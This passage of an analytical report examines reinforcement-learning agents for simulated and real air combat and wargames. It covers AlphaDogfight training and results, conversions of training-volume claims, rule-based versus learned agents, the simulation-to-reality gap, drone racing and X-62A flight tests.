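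The version Lockheed Martin submitted for the final fought 100 test engagements against each shooter flying alone. It beat the conservative shooter 62 times and lost 26, and beat the aggressive one 65 times and lost 16, with the rest drawn. Switching between policies therefore worked better than relying on either shooter. But the engineers had used individual lower-level policies as training opponents, so the scores are weaker evidence of how the agent would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

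The test scores also suggest that a little shaping helped the selector, even though its lower-level policies could already fly and shoot. One later version had a reward for hits alone, without the shaping terms for pointing and altitude. Across 300 test engagements, it had 91 more wins than losses. Two versions with the same three lower-level policies and the shaping terms included had margins of 119 and 126. The starting positions in training also differed, and chance probably played a part, because two versions that differed only by a day of training had margins of 116 and 134.

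### Opponents and curricula

A policy trained against a single opponent, even a strong one, can learn to beat that opponent and few others. Self-play has a similar weakness if the agent meets only its latest copy. As in rock-paper-scissors, a new version may beat the previous one but lose to an older one. The Coliseum, the Johns Hopkins laboratory's training software, stores past versions to guard against this.

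The Coliseum uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, to choose opponents. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. For example, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent of the points. The Coliseum favours strong opponents, so the newest agent mostly fights opponents that could beat it, with an occasional weaker one for variety. DeMay and colleagues think an agent needs opponents that are both varied and similar to it in skill to prevent overfitting, in which it becomes too specialised in the opponents it has met.

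PHANG-MAN began with easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the engineers added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, single lower-level policies and imitations of other companies' agents. It trained against 30 opponents as well as itself. The software picked an opponent more often if PHANG-MAN had struggled against it in their last 100 fights. Each opponent's chance of being picked stayed between 0.2 and 11.7 per cent, so even the easiest would appear about 20 times in 10,000 fights, often enough to reveal whether the agent had forgotten how to beat it.

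Heron built a larger pool. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that its agent had trained against a league of 102 others, which differed in their rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. He said this variety was why the agent could beat opponents it had never faced.

Changing the opponents is one form of curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts easy and gradually becomes the real one. A developer can also change the task itself, for example by starting the agent behind a target that flies straight, then letting the target turn, and finally starting both aircraft on equal terms. In the Coliseum, the software moved one stage closer to the full dogfight whenever the agent reached the required win rate. DeMay and colleagues argue that a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary. The developer still has to design the stages, but in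 the last one the agent can train on the real score, which leaves it freer to find tactics the developer did not expect.

### What "billions of battles" means

Developers and journalists often report how much training a policy has had, but they use different units. A step is one decision by the policy. An engagement is a whole fight, which in the AlphaDogfight Trials could contain thousands of steps. Simulated hours are the total flying time of all the copies running in parallel. A "year of experience" may mean a year of non-stop flying or only the hours a human pilot flies in a year, which is 200 to 250 at best according to Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*.

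A training run can sound much larger when it is measured in control steps rather than hours. One of PHANG-MAN's training runs consisted of tens of thousands of engagements. If there were 50,000 and each lasted the full five minutes, the agent flew for about 4,200 hours, or 750 million control steps.

Heron's total of 4 billion shows how sources mix up the units. Aviation Week gives it as "training examples" but also writes of billions of dogfights, and DIGIT calls it 4 billion simulations. If the total counted complete dogfights, Heron would have had to simulate more than 1,300 every second during its roughly five weeks of training. Even at only a minute each, they would add up to some 7,600 years of flying. The figure makes much more sense as a number of steps. Heron's agent made about ten decisions a second, so 4 billion of them would take about 111,000 hours, or nearly 13 years. That still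 does not match the "30 years' experience" that Aviation Week attributes to the agent.

The figures for Centaur, the Helsing agent that flew on Saab's Gripen E, are also hard to reconcile. Helsing's Antoine Bordes told European Security & Defence (2025) that the agent had flown the equivalent of about 50 "pilot years" in a few hours. Defense News (2025) took this to mean 50 years of human pilot experience, which would be at most 12,500 hours. But GovConExec reports more than 500,000 flight hours, citing Helsing's website, and ZME Science repeats another Helsing executive's claim that Centaur gained a million in 72 hours.

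Fifty years of non-stop flying is about 438,000 hours, which is fairly close to the website's figure. At the speed implied by the claim of a million hours, though, it would take more than 30 hours of computing, not "a few". The figures may come from different training runs. Helsing (2025) claims decades in 24 hours but does not define a year, and Helsing's product page, *Autonomous air dominance*, claims human-level performance but gives no number of hours.

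The table converts the claims into common units, with assumptions where the developers left something out.

| Published figure | Simulated flying hours | Years of non-stop flying | Years at 250 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHANG-MAN: tens of thousands of engagements in one run (assuming 50,000 of five minutes each) | 4,200 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Heron: 4 billion training examples (assuming steps, ten a second) | 111,000 | 13 | 440 |
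| Centaur: 50 pilot years (assuming 250 hours each) | 12,500 | 1.4 | 50 |
| Centaur: 500,000 flight hours | 500,000 | 57 | 2,000 |
| Centaur: one million flight hours | 1,000,000 | 114 | 4,000 |

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the company trained agents to evade missiles in billions of simulated missions within hours. The count may be accurate, because dodging one missile takes much less time than a dogfight and a simplified simulator can run very fast. It doesn't fit in the table because, without the length of a mission, it can't be converted into simulated hours or compared with Heron's figure.

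Even the same number of hours would not give a human pilot and an agent the same experience. A pilot's flying hours include take-offs, landings and long stretches without an opponent, while PHANG-MAN's shooters began every fight within firing range. But a new pilot does not need thousands of crashes to learn to avoid the ground. More simulated hours also cannot correct a mistake in the simulator, because every hour contains the same mistake. The volume of training mostly reflects computing power and is a poor measure of how well an agent fights.

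### What methods of 2025 and 2026 add

PHANG-MAN learned in one detailed model of the F-16, which needed so much computing that it limited how fast the agent could train. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School took another approach in Have Remy, the project behind the missile-evasion agents. According to Aerospace America, engineers put dozens of agents through simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random, a technique called domain randomisation. For example, a developer might vary from run to run the aircraft's weight or the delay before it responds to the controls. A policy that copes with all the variations is more likely to cope with the real aircraft, provided that reality falls within their range.

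The best agents then moved to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulators. This sequence reserves the simulations that need the most computation for agents that have already performed well in simpler ones. One drawback may be that a policy that has to work for many slightly different aircraft flies each of them less precisely than one trained for that aircraft alone.

PHANG-MAN received its opponent's exact position, so the current state contained nearly everything it needed. Two of its 13 versions had an additional network that processed past states, but the engineers left it out of later versions. An agent with real sensors has only partial information, so it has more use for a memory. If an opponent disappears from the radar, the agent has to choose its next move based on where the opponent was and how it was flying.

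Self-play can work under such conditions. In the online strategy game Generals.io, players see only the squares next to their own territory, yet an agent trained by self-play reached the top of the ladder. For air combat, public sources describe the agents' inputs in more detail than their training. Centaur is meant for fights beyond visual range, and its inputs include sensor data, the mission plan, rules of engagement and tasks from a command system, according to European Security & Defence. Helsing names self-play as the training method but gives no reward function or list of opponents.

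Lockheed Martin presents the X-62A's 2026 intercepts using its infrared sensor as a move from simulated to real target data. A single infrared sensor shows the direction of a heat source well but does not measure its distance directly, and several of PHANG-MAN's rewards depended on distance. The company does not explain how it trained the newer agent to deal with this uncertainty.

Training several aircraft to fight together is even harder. If a team of four wins and all its members receive the same reward, that reward gives the algorithm little information about which of them contributed. Rewarding each aircraft only for its own hits may make them compete for shots when one should be protecting another. Each aircraft also has to adapt to teammates whose policies are changing during training. In 2020 DARPA planned to move from one-against-one dogfights to two against one and two against two,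 and in 2025 Helsing described collaborative scenarios as its next step. Neither has published an account of multi-aircraft training as detailed as the one for PHANG-MAN.

Adding more levels to a hierarchy does not necessarily improve performance. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Black (2024) built a hierarchy for the ground wargame Atlatl in which a learned commander directed learned managers, who directed learned operators. The structure resembles a military chain of command and, like PHANG-MAN's, divides a hard problem into smaller ones, but it did not improve performance in the initial tests.

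## Learned against scripted agents: what the contests show

The best-known evidence that learning beats scripted rules comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, where an agent trained by reinforcement learning won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5 to 0. But in a ground wargame with far more test games, a policy that learned to control every unit lost heavily to a simple script, and a combination of the two did best.

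### The AlphaDogfight tournament

The eight teams included a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. In November 2019 and January 2020, they fought only the Johns Hopkins laboratory's practice opponents. They first fought each other in May 2020, in a round that DARPA added when the pandemic delayed the final. The final, in August, lasted three days and ended with a knockout round among the top four.

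DeMay and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2 over 20 engagements, and that Heron Systems beat Aurora by 17 to 2 and then Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. At least five of the engagements between Lockheed Martin and PhysicsAI ended without a kill. An agent evenly matched with its opponent would win 16 or more fights in about one of every 170 20-fight matches, so luck is an unlikely explanation for Heron's victory over Lockheed Martin.

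Both finalists had used reinforcement learning in a field that included expert systems, which counts in favour of reinforcement learning. But the scores reflect whole teams, which also differed in their engineers, computers and training opponents, and the final did not match a learned agent against a scripted one. The scripted practice opponents were also a weak test of what rules can do, since even the best of them represented only a novice pilot.

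### How head-on attacks decided the fights

Heron's agent, Falco, turned hard towards its opponent at the start and did its damage while the two aircraft flew at each other. The contest's damage formula made this very effective. Two aircraft approaching nose to nose at a combined speed of 1,250 feet per second would cross the firing zone, from 3,000 feet to 500 feet apart, in two seconds. The damage rate over that distance averages 0.5 per second, so an agent that kept its opponent in the cone throughout would do 1.0 damage, exactly enough to destroy it. If one agent holds its aim for 90 per cent of the approach and the other for 70 per cent, the first is left with about 0.3 of its health and the second with 0.1, so the second will probably not survive another pass.

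Holding that aim gets harder as the aircraft close, because the cone is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet but only 17 feet across at 500. Benjamin Bell of Heron told Aviation Week that Falco won many of its fights with Lockheed Martin's agent by holding its aim better while the two aircraft pointed at each other. It gained its lead in the fractions of a second when the other agent's aim slipped. Bell credited a control strategy that favoured smooth movements. Falco set its controls only about ten times a second, while Lockheed Martin's agent did so 50 times.

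The human opponent, identified only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He flew from a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. All five fights began from neutral positions, and they took about ten minutes in total. Falco won the first four quickly at the merge, the point where two approaching aircraft pass each other. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring out of the plane of the fight, then took the fight down towards the hard deck. Heron's earlier agents had often flown below the hard deck when on the defensive, but Falco stayed above it and won again.

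Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. An agent that beat him only 55 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of winning all five. Banger did have one advantage, since he could change his tactics between fights while the rules kept Falco from learning during the event.

### Reservations about the 5 to 0 result

Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator at the event, credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability". But he limited the finding to "this specific scenario", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*.

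Falco's aim depended on the simulator's exact data about both aircraft. It had to keep the target within about 1 degree of its nose, and a sensor error of that size could have made it miss. The laboratory tried to give Banger equivalent information through his headset, including the distance, the closing speed and an enlarged image of the other aircraft, but he still had to read the display and move the controls by hand.

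Banger also used conventional tactics. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle of gun attacks to 135 degrees, which excludes head-on shots. Both aircraft routinely broke these rules in the match, but Banger had built his habits around them. He told FlightGlobal that he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something and that the agent exploited this. *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Falco stayed within the F-16's limits, so its advantage did not come from turns that would break a real aircraft.

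The training rules exist partly to prevent accidents, but they also protect pilots in combat. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine Beats Man in Air Combat Simulations* points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. The contest's damage formula did not account for this danger, so it probably overstated the tactic's value for a crewed aircraft. An air force might accept the risk for an uncrewed one. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him in combat.

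Some of the simplifications helped the pilot, since the repeated hard turns would have tired him in a real F-16. Others helped the agent. For example, the cone that replaced the gun meant Falco did not have to learn when to pull the trigger, and Bell said training data for this was very sparse.

Even without these reservations, the match would show only that a learned agent could beat a person. A scripted agent with the same exact information and a good aiming routine might have beaten Banger too.

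### ALPHA and rules found by search

Four years earlier, a rule-based agent called ALPHA had beaten another weapons-school graduate in simulation. The company Psibernetix developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory as an opponent for pilots in training. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA as a set of fuzzy if-then rules that a search program adjusted. One rule fires a missile if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the expected accuracy of the shot is very high.

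Such a system normally needs a rule for every combination of inputs, so ten inputs with three levels each, such as "near", "medium" and "far", would require 3^10, or 59,049, rules. ALPHA used more than 150 inputs, so its developers divided the problem into a tree of small rule systems, each of which passes its result to the next. Replacing the ten-input system with nine two-input systems would require only 81 rules, nine for each system. However, the tree may miss interactions between inputs in different branches.

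The search program scored each version of ALPHA, rewarding kills and penalising missed shots and losses. It also lowered the score continuously as the threat to each aircraft rose, so a version that won safely scored higher than one that barely escaped. ALPHA first trained against a controller that the Air Force laboratory already used, and later against fixed versions of itself. All of this ran on a cheap desktop computer.

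ALPHA's test mission included some of the uncertainty that the AlphaDogfight Trials left out. Four ALPHA aircraft fought two opponents beyond visual range, with noisy sensors that could fail and without knowing in advance how many enemies they faced. The opponents had longer-range missiles and support from a radar aircraft. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel, easily beat the older controller, but the mature version of ALPHA shot him down every time, and he never scored a kill against it.

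This evidence is weaker than the AlphaDogfight scores. Ernest and Cohen do not say how many fights took place, and they left the formal results for later publications. ALPHA outnumbered its opponents two to one, and Lee, a co-author, had helped develop its tactics. In one of these tactics, an aircraft fires a missile that will probably miss, to make the target turn away and towards a second attacker. The developers combined search with advice from pilots, so it is hard to tell which produced the manoeuvre.

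ALPHA still weakens the claim that learning beats rules, because it was made of rules and beat both the older controller and a skilled pilot. Scripted agents may lose mainly because people choose the thresholds and combinations of their rules by hand, and a search through many simulated fights can often find better ones.

### A wargame with scripts, learning and a hybrid

Black and Darken compared the approaches more directly in Atlatl, their simple ground wargame. Each side had six or nine units on a map of 10 by 10 hexagons with one or two cities. A game lasted 40 phases, 20 for each side. Controlling all the cities earned 24 points per phase, or 960 over a whole game, and destroying a unit earned 100. The score was the blue side's points minus the red side's.

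The scripted agent always played red. Blue was the same script, a learned policy that chose every unit's moves, or the hybrid, in which each learned manager directed three scripted units. The researchers ran the experiment with five random seeds, which determined the scenarios and the course of training. For each seed, each type of blue agent played 100,000 games.

| Seed | Script | Learned control of each unit | Learned managers with scripted units |
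|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 |
| Published mean | −0.9 | −603.4 | 490.0 |

The script's published mean does not match its five scores, which average about +45, but correcting it would not change the ranking. The hybrid beat the script on every seed, by about 130 to 735 points. The hybrid's mean score of 490 is roughly what a side would earn by holding the cities for 20 phases.

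The purely learned agent did badly because its task was too large to learn in ten million training steps. Black and Darken had expected this, since their earlier agents of this kind had succeeded only on maps of up to 5 by 5 hexagons. On the larger map, the agent received 1,800 input values, while a manager received 833 because the researchers had compressed its map. The agent also had to learn to move and fight from scratch, whereas even an untrained manager commanded units that attacked any enemy in range.

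The learned agent also needed many more decisions per game. With six units and 20 turns, it could make 120, so ten million steps would cover about 83,000 games if it lost no units. A manager chose far less often because it waited for its units to arrive. If two managers each made five choices per game and every choice counted as a step, the same number of steps would cover a million games.

The learned agent also had to make more decisions before it received a reward. Both types of learner discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.93 per decision. If six units needed five turns to reach a city, the reward came after 30 decisions and counted for 11 per cent of its value. A manager could send its units there with one decision and receive the reward when they arrived. Black and Darken think this made it easier for the managers to learn which choices had worked.

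The scores give some idea of how the learned agent failed. On seed 4, they hardly varied over 100,000 games, which suggests that its units did much the same thing whatever the enemy did. On seed 5, the mean was below −960, so the agent must have lost units as well as cities.

Both types of learner were still improving when training stopped, and more training might have changed the result, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning would always fail at this task. The scores are also less certain than 100,000 games would suggest. The games measure each trained agent very precisely, but each type had only five training runs, and the hybrid's results ranged from 13 to 692.

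The hybrid's advantage may also be narrower than it looks. It was trained and tested on the same ten scenarios per seed, against the same script, so it could have learned where to send its units on those maps and how to exploit that script's behaviour. In his dissertation, Black reports that he could not get the hybrid to generalise to an unlimited supply of new scenarios. The script could play any of them immediately without training, which would matter to a staff that had to set up a new wargame every week.

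### Wargames and planning tools in 2025 and 2026

Results from other games are also a reason for caution about tests against a single opponent. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) compares two learned systems in a real-time strategy game. One uses a "strategist" to choose general commands and a learned policy to carry them out, while the other uses a single policy for everything. The two-level system won 97 of 100 decisive games between them. Against the winner of a 2024 competition, however, the single policy won 100 games and the two-level system 95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fixed set of commands worked about as well as letting the strategist adapt to its opponents. Each system was trained only once.

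Military planners have a harder problem, because the terrain, the enemy and the mission change each time. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute meant to suggest courses of action, the alternative plans that a leader compares before an operation. A leader enters the positions and mission in the Army's existing planning software, and the tool recreates the situation in a simulator, where an agent trains to carry out the mission. The tool has to produce results within six hours, because small units often have no more time to plan.

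In the first test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a simulated version of a training village in California. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed on a computer that cost about $4,000 to $5,000. After 3.8 hours, the agent's rewards had levelled off, but the squad had not destroyed the enemy. Corbett then tried four variations of the training. Only one produced any enemy kills, and it also produced friendly losses. He judged none of them successful.

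Corbett attributes the result to the agent settling too early on a mediocre solution. His reward values suggest how this may have happened. The squad gained 0.002 points whenever it moved closer to the enemy and lost only 0.0008 when it moved away. Over a 5,000-step episode, constantly advancing could earn as much as 10 points, while killing ten enemies and destroying their squad earned 9.5. Even walking back and forth would have produced a net gain. The original version averaged 7.75 points with no recorded kills, so most of its reward probably came from movement. If so, more training with the same reward formula might not have helped.

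Corbett's results differ from those in dogfighting even though Corbett used soft actor-critic, the same algorithm that trained Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN. PHANG-MAN's engineers had weeks to train it and correct its rewards, whereas a platoon leader with a new mission has a few hours and nobody to redesign the reward formula.

Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough for planning at this speed. He proposes starting from the leader's plan, which should be much better than random movement even if it is not the best. One method would train the agent to imitate the plan. Another would use the plan as an example but let the agent depart from it when other actions earned more reward. He has not yet tested either method.

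Researchers on board wargames have used human knowledge for similar reasons. According to *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), some earlier systems forced the best action in certain positions, and others used hand-written functions to simplify the game. A more recent system learned from human examples only to speed up early training.

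*WGSR-Bench* (2025), a Chinese test of strategic reasoning in wargames, describes another kind of hybrid agent, in which a language model assesses the situation and sets objectives, and rule-based functions turn them into plans. The researchers judged the language models' strategic reasoning to be at an early stage. Their agent is not a test of reinforcement learning, but like Black and Darken's hybrid, it leaves the more routine work to written rules.

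In late 2025, the US Air Force asked companies for wargames in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and could play against each other or against people. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that the service plans to use AI for both American and enemy forces. Eliahu Niewood, the official in charge of its studies and analysis, admitted that the service does not really know how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information under which commanders decide. An agent trained without it might learn plans that depend on information a real commander would not have, much as Falco's aim depended on knowing exact positions.

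### When learning has the advantage

Speed gives software an advantage over people but doesn't favour learned policies over scripts. Ernest and Cohen put human visual reaction time at 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, so Falco could adjust its controls one to three times before a pilot had reacted. ALPHA ran its rules for four aircraft 154 times a second. Learning is more useful where good performance depends on continuous, precise control that people would struggle to write down as rules, as in the head-on attacks.

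Reinforcement learning also needs a simulator that is fast and accurate enough for the task. The dogfight simulator ran much faster than real time, and a fight between two aircraft involved few of the complications of ground combat. Corbett's simulator was fast too, but its soldiers could not take cover in buildings or call for artillery. A policy that did better in that simulator might still have been a poor plan for a real squad. A good simulator also helps rule-based agents if a search program adjusts their rules, as ALPHA's did.

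A clear score also helps an agent learn. In a dogfight, the agent has to damage the opponent and survive, and the result is known within minutes. DARPA's Tim Grayson told Aviation Week that the agency chose dogfighting because it was a "closed-world problem" that an algorithm could learn well. He thought machines were still a long way from handling battle management and strategic decisions. A commander may have to weigh the value of a village against casualties, ammunition and the next day's operation, and a scoring formula with slightly wrong weights can reward the wrong plan.

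Scripts are more useful when the situation changes often, there is little time to train and people already know a reasonable way to act. A hybrid makes sense when this is true of only part of the task. In Atlatl, people could easily write rules for attacking a nearby enemy, but it was harder to specify where each group should go. In a dogfight, aiming may be hard to script, but people could still write rules for when to start or leave the fight.

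## From simulator to aircraft: how far the shift has gone

The tournaments and wargames described so far took place entirely in simulation, and most of the agents competed in the simulator they had trained in. A real aircraft never matches its simulator exactly. Still, since December 2022, learned agents have flown fighter jets in the United States and Sweden, with safety pilots aboard. Public evidence for tactics learned by reinforcement learning goes no further than demonstrations like these, and the organisers have released few results.

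### Why a trained policy can fail in the air

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a simulator and the real world. It can make a trained policy behave worse, or just differently, once it controls a real machine. Part of the gap comes from the flight model, the equations that predict how an aircraft responds to its controls. If the real aircraft has more drag than the simulated one, it will lose more speed in a turn that worked in training. An idealised simulator can also favour movements that real hardware handles badly. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of obstacle-avoiding drones, points out that jerky movements may be the best choice in such a simulator but strain a real drone's rotors and make the drone harder to control.

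Sensors also add errors. The AlphaDogfight agents received exact positions, whereas the obstacle-avoiding drone had to work with noisy depth images and estimates of its own motion that drifted over time.

Delays matter most at high speed. A drone flying at 28 metres per second, about the top speed in a race described below, travels a metre in 36 milliseconds. Measurements can also arrive less often than they did in training. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that an interceptor's policy was trained on 40 to 50 measurements a second but received only 10 to 20 in early test flights. At 10 measurements a second, a policy that acts 50 times a second makes five decisions from each measurement.

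The interceptor's early flights went badly, and its developers could not tell whether the fault lay in the learned controller or in the system that located the target. They had the aircraft chase a target that existed only in software, in six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one. The aircraft could intercept it, so the developers concluded that the controller had transferred successfully. The flights also produced behaviour not seen in training, where an engagement ended when the interceptor reached its target. The aircraft flew through the virtual target and, in at least three engagements, turned sharply to find it again.

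Real opponents may also behave differently from those in training. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a policy trained only in simulation flew a real drone in pursuit of an evader. The evader existed only on a ground computer, and a motion-capture system in the small indoor arena measured the real drone's position 200 times a second. The demonstration tested the flight model and the delays, but not whether the policy could handle an unfamiliar opponent or find one outdoors.

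### Ways to narrow the gap

Domain randomisation, which Lockheed Martin used for its missile-evasion agents, trains a policy on many simulated versions of the same aircraft. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training software varied a drone's drag coefficients by up to 50 per cent in either direction and set the delay anywhere from 4 to 36 milliseconds. If a coefficient's normal value is 1.0, one simulated flight might use 0.6 with a delay of 30 milliseconds, and another 1.4 with a delay of 8 milliseconds.

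The researchers who worked on the obstacle-avoiding drone varied its mass and its resistance to rotation by only 10 per cent. They also blurred the simulated depth images, because they found that blurring most closely matched the errors they saw outdoors.

Developers can also fit the simulator to flight data, which requires a way to measure the gap. *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a drone simulator, compares paired flights in simulation and reality:

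```
gap = √( (e₁² + e₂² + ... + eₙ²) / n )
```

Each e is the distance between the simulated drone and the real one at one moment, and n is the number of moments. Errors of 2, 3 and 6 centimetres give a gap of 4.0 centimetres, slightly more than their average of 3.7, because squaring gives large errors more weight. For a popular research drone, the new simulator's gap was in the range of centimetres and at least 46 per cent smaller than those of two widely used simulators. The simulated drone therefore moves much like the real one on the paths the researchers flew, but the gap does not measure how an opponent would behave.

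Another option is to limit what the policy controls. *BVR Sim* (Sun, 2026) describes a simulator for combat beyond visual range in which the policy chooses only a heading, an altitude, a speed and when to fire. An ordinary controller turns these choices into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. A policy trained only on the F-16 could therefore fly four other simulated aircraft without retraining. Once the controllers had been adapted to each type, it won 45.5 per cent of its fights on average.

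Between flights, developers can also compare a recorded flight with the simulation, correct the simulation where the two differ, and retrain the policy. This is much cheaper and safer with a small drone than with a fighter jet, because a crash destroys some parts and endangers nobody. Drone racing therefore has the best public record of how learned policies perform outside the simulator.

### What drone racing shows

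Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that their drone Swift had won races against three human champions. The researchers combined reinforcement learning in simulation with data from the physical world, including motion-capture measurements.

A contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was harder in this respect. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the course. A team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands won with a system described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). One program estimated the drone's position from the camera and motion sensors. A small learned policy, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, then sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. Its training used no images.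 Guido de Croon, a member of the team, said the policy had learned in a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator" (Live Science, *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*).

The Delft drone won knockout heats against three world champions. It finished two of the heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds. The official results list no finishing time for any of its three opponents, or for the drone in the final, so crashes apparently affected the outcome as much as speed did.

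Before and during the event, the team used its simulator to estimate how each policy would perform. Real finishing times came close to the simulated averages, but the simulator predicted crashes much less reliably. In simulation, every policy completed about 90 per cent of its flights, even with the drone's characteristics varied by 30 per cent. In the air, a cautious policy called M23 completed 38 of 43 flights, but the faster M17 completed only five of seven. Some of the real crashes came from errors in the position estimates, which the simulator did not model accurately.

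Both of M17's crashes began when hard turns and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's 16 g limit, causing the software to miscalculate the drone's position. The team replaced the faulty readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the next three flights succeeded. On other flights, camera cables touched nearby electronics and corrupted up to 75 per cent of the images. One drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Bahnam and colleagues note that their policy relies on perfect position estimates, so better flying skills alone would not have prevented these failures.

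The team also corrected its software between flights. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and the camera's angle shifted after crashes and repairs. To measure the new angle, the team flew the course with one of its safer policies. A program then searched for the camera angles at which the predicted outlines of the gates best matched the recorded images. In one case, 40 attempts raised the overlap between outlines and images from 64 to 78 per cent.

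The team retrained some of its policies during the competition. It developed M16, its fastest, from M17 by changing the rewards and varying some of the drone's characteristics less. It trained M23, the slowest, with the most variation. This fits the idea that preparing a policy for many possible aircraft makes it slower on the real one. But the rewards also differed, so the variation may not have caused the difference in speed.

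At the next championship, in January 2026, a human pilot beat the fastest autonomous drone. TII Racing, the team of an Abu Dhabi research institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, and the Delft team came second at 12.832, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. TII's drone then lost a best-of-nine final to the human champion Minchan Kim, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The score was four races each when the drone hit a gate and could not recover.

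A TII researcher told the Arabic edition of Khaleej Times that human pilots can recover after a collision but her team's drone cannot. She also said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make the aircraft lose control. Other drones also caused problems when four autonomous drones raced together. Two hit gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course. In 2025, the Delft drone had similarly flown into a competitor that it could not detect.

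### The X-62A, from simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

The X-62A, a two-seat aircraft that can imitate the handling of other types, first flew under AI control between 1 and 16 December 2022. Agents from two programmes flew it 12 times at Edwards Air Force Base in California, against simulated opponents. The agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) programme fought beyond visual range. Those from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials, practised dogfighting.

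According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four developers supplied the dogfighting agents, including the Johns Hopkins laboratory and PhysicsAI, an AlphaDogfight semi-finalist. Because the opponents and weapons were simulated, the flights mainly tested whether the agents could control a real jet. Agents flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy And Changing The Face Of Air Power* (2023).

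Engineers could swap one programme's agent for the other's in minutes. AFRL says its team could also update an agent using flight data and fly the new version within hours. DARPA manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify. DARPA published no scores.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. Both totals appear to cover the whole period from the first installation of agents to the dogfights, not just the dogfights. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of how much the agents learned, because training changes a network's weights, not its code. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA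 project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that some of the work went into safety software and that the team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day.

The tests began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose engagements. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have collided in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights.

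However, the F-16 sent the agent its own position and movement over a data link between equipment pods on the two aircraft, as Hefron acknowledged in remarks that TWZ quotes. No enemy would provide this information. The data contained some noise, so it was less exact than in the AlphaDogfight simulator, but the agent did not have to find or track its opponent. The X-62A had no sensors of its own that could track another aircraft in every direction.

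James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, defended this approach, arguing that with good data on the opponent, testers could study other differences between simulation and flight one at a time. He said they had found many but did not list them.

Officials also refused to say who won, citing national security. Some websites give a score for these dogfights, but the military has not released one. Hefron told Breaking Defense that asking who won misses much of what the tests achieved. That is reasonable if the tests were meant to show that an agent could fly safely near another aircraft. But without a score, outsiders can't tell whether the agents fought as well in the air as in the simulator.

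Fortune (2024) reported about two dozen similar flights by the following May. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told reporters that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork". The developers fed the flight data back into the simulator for further training.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

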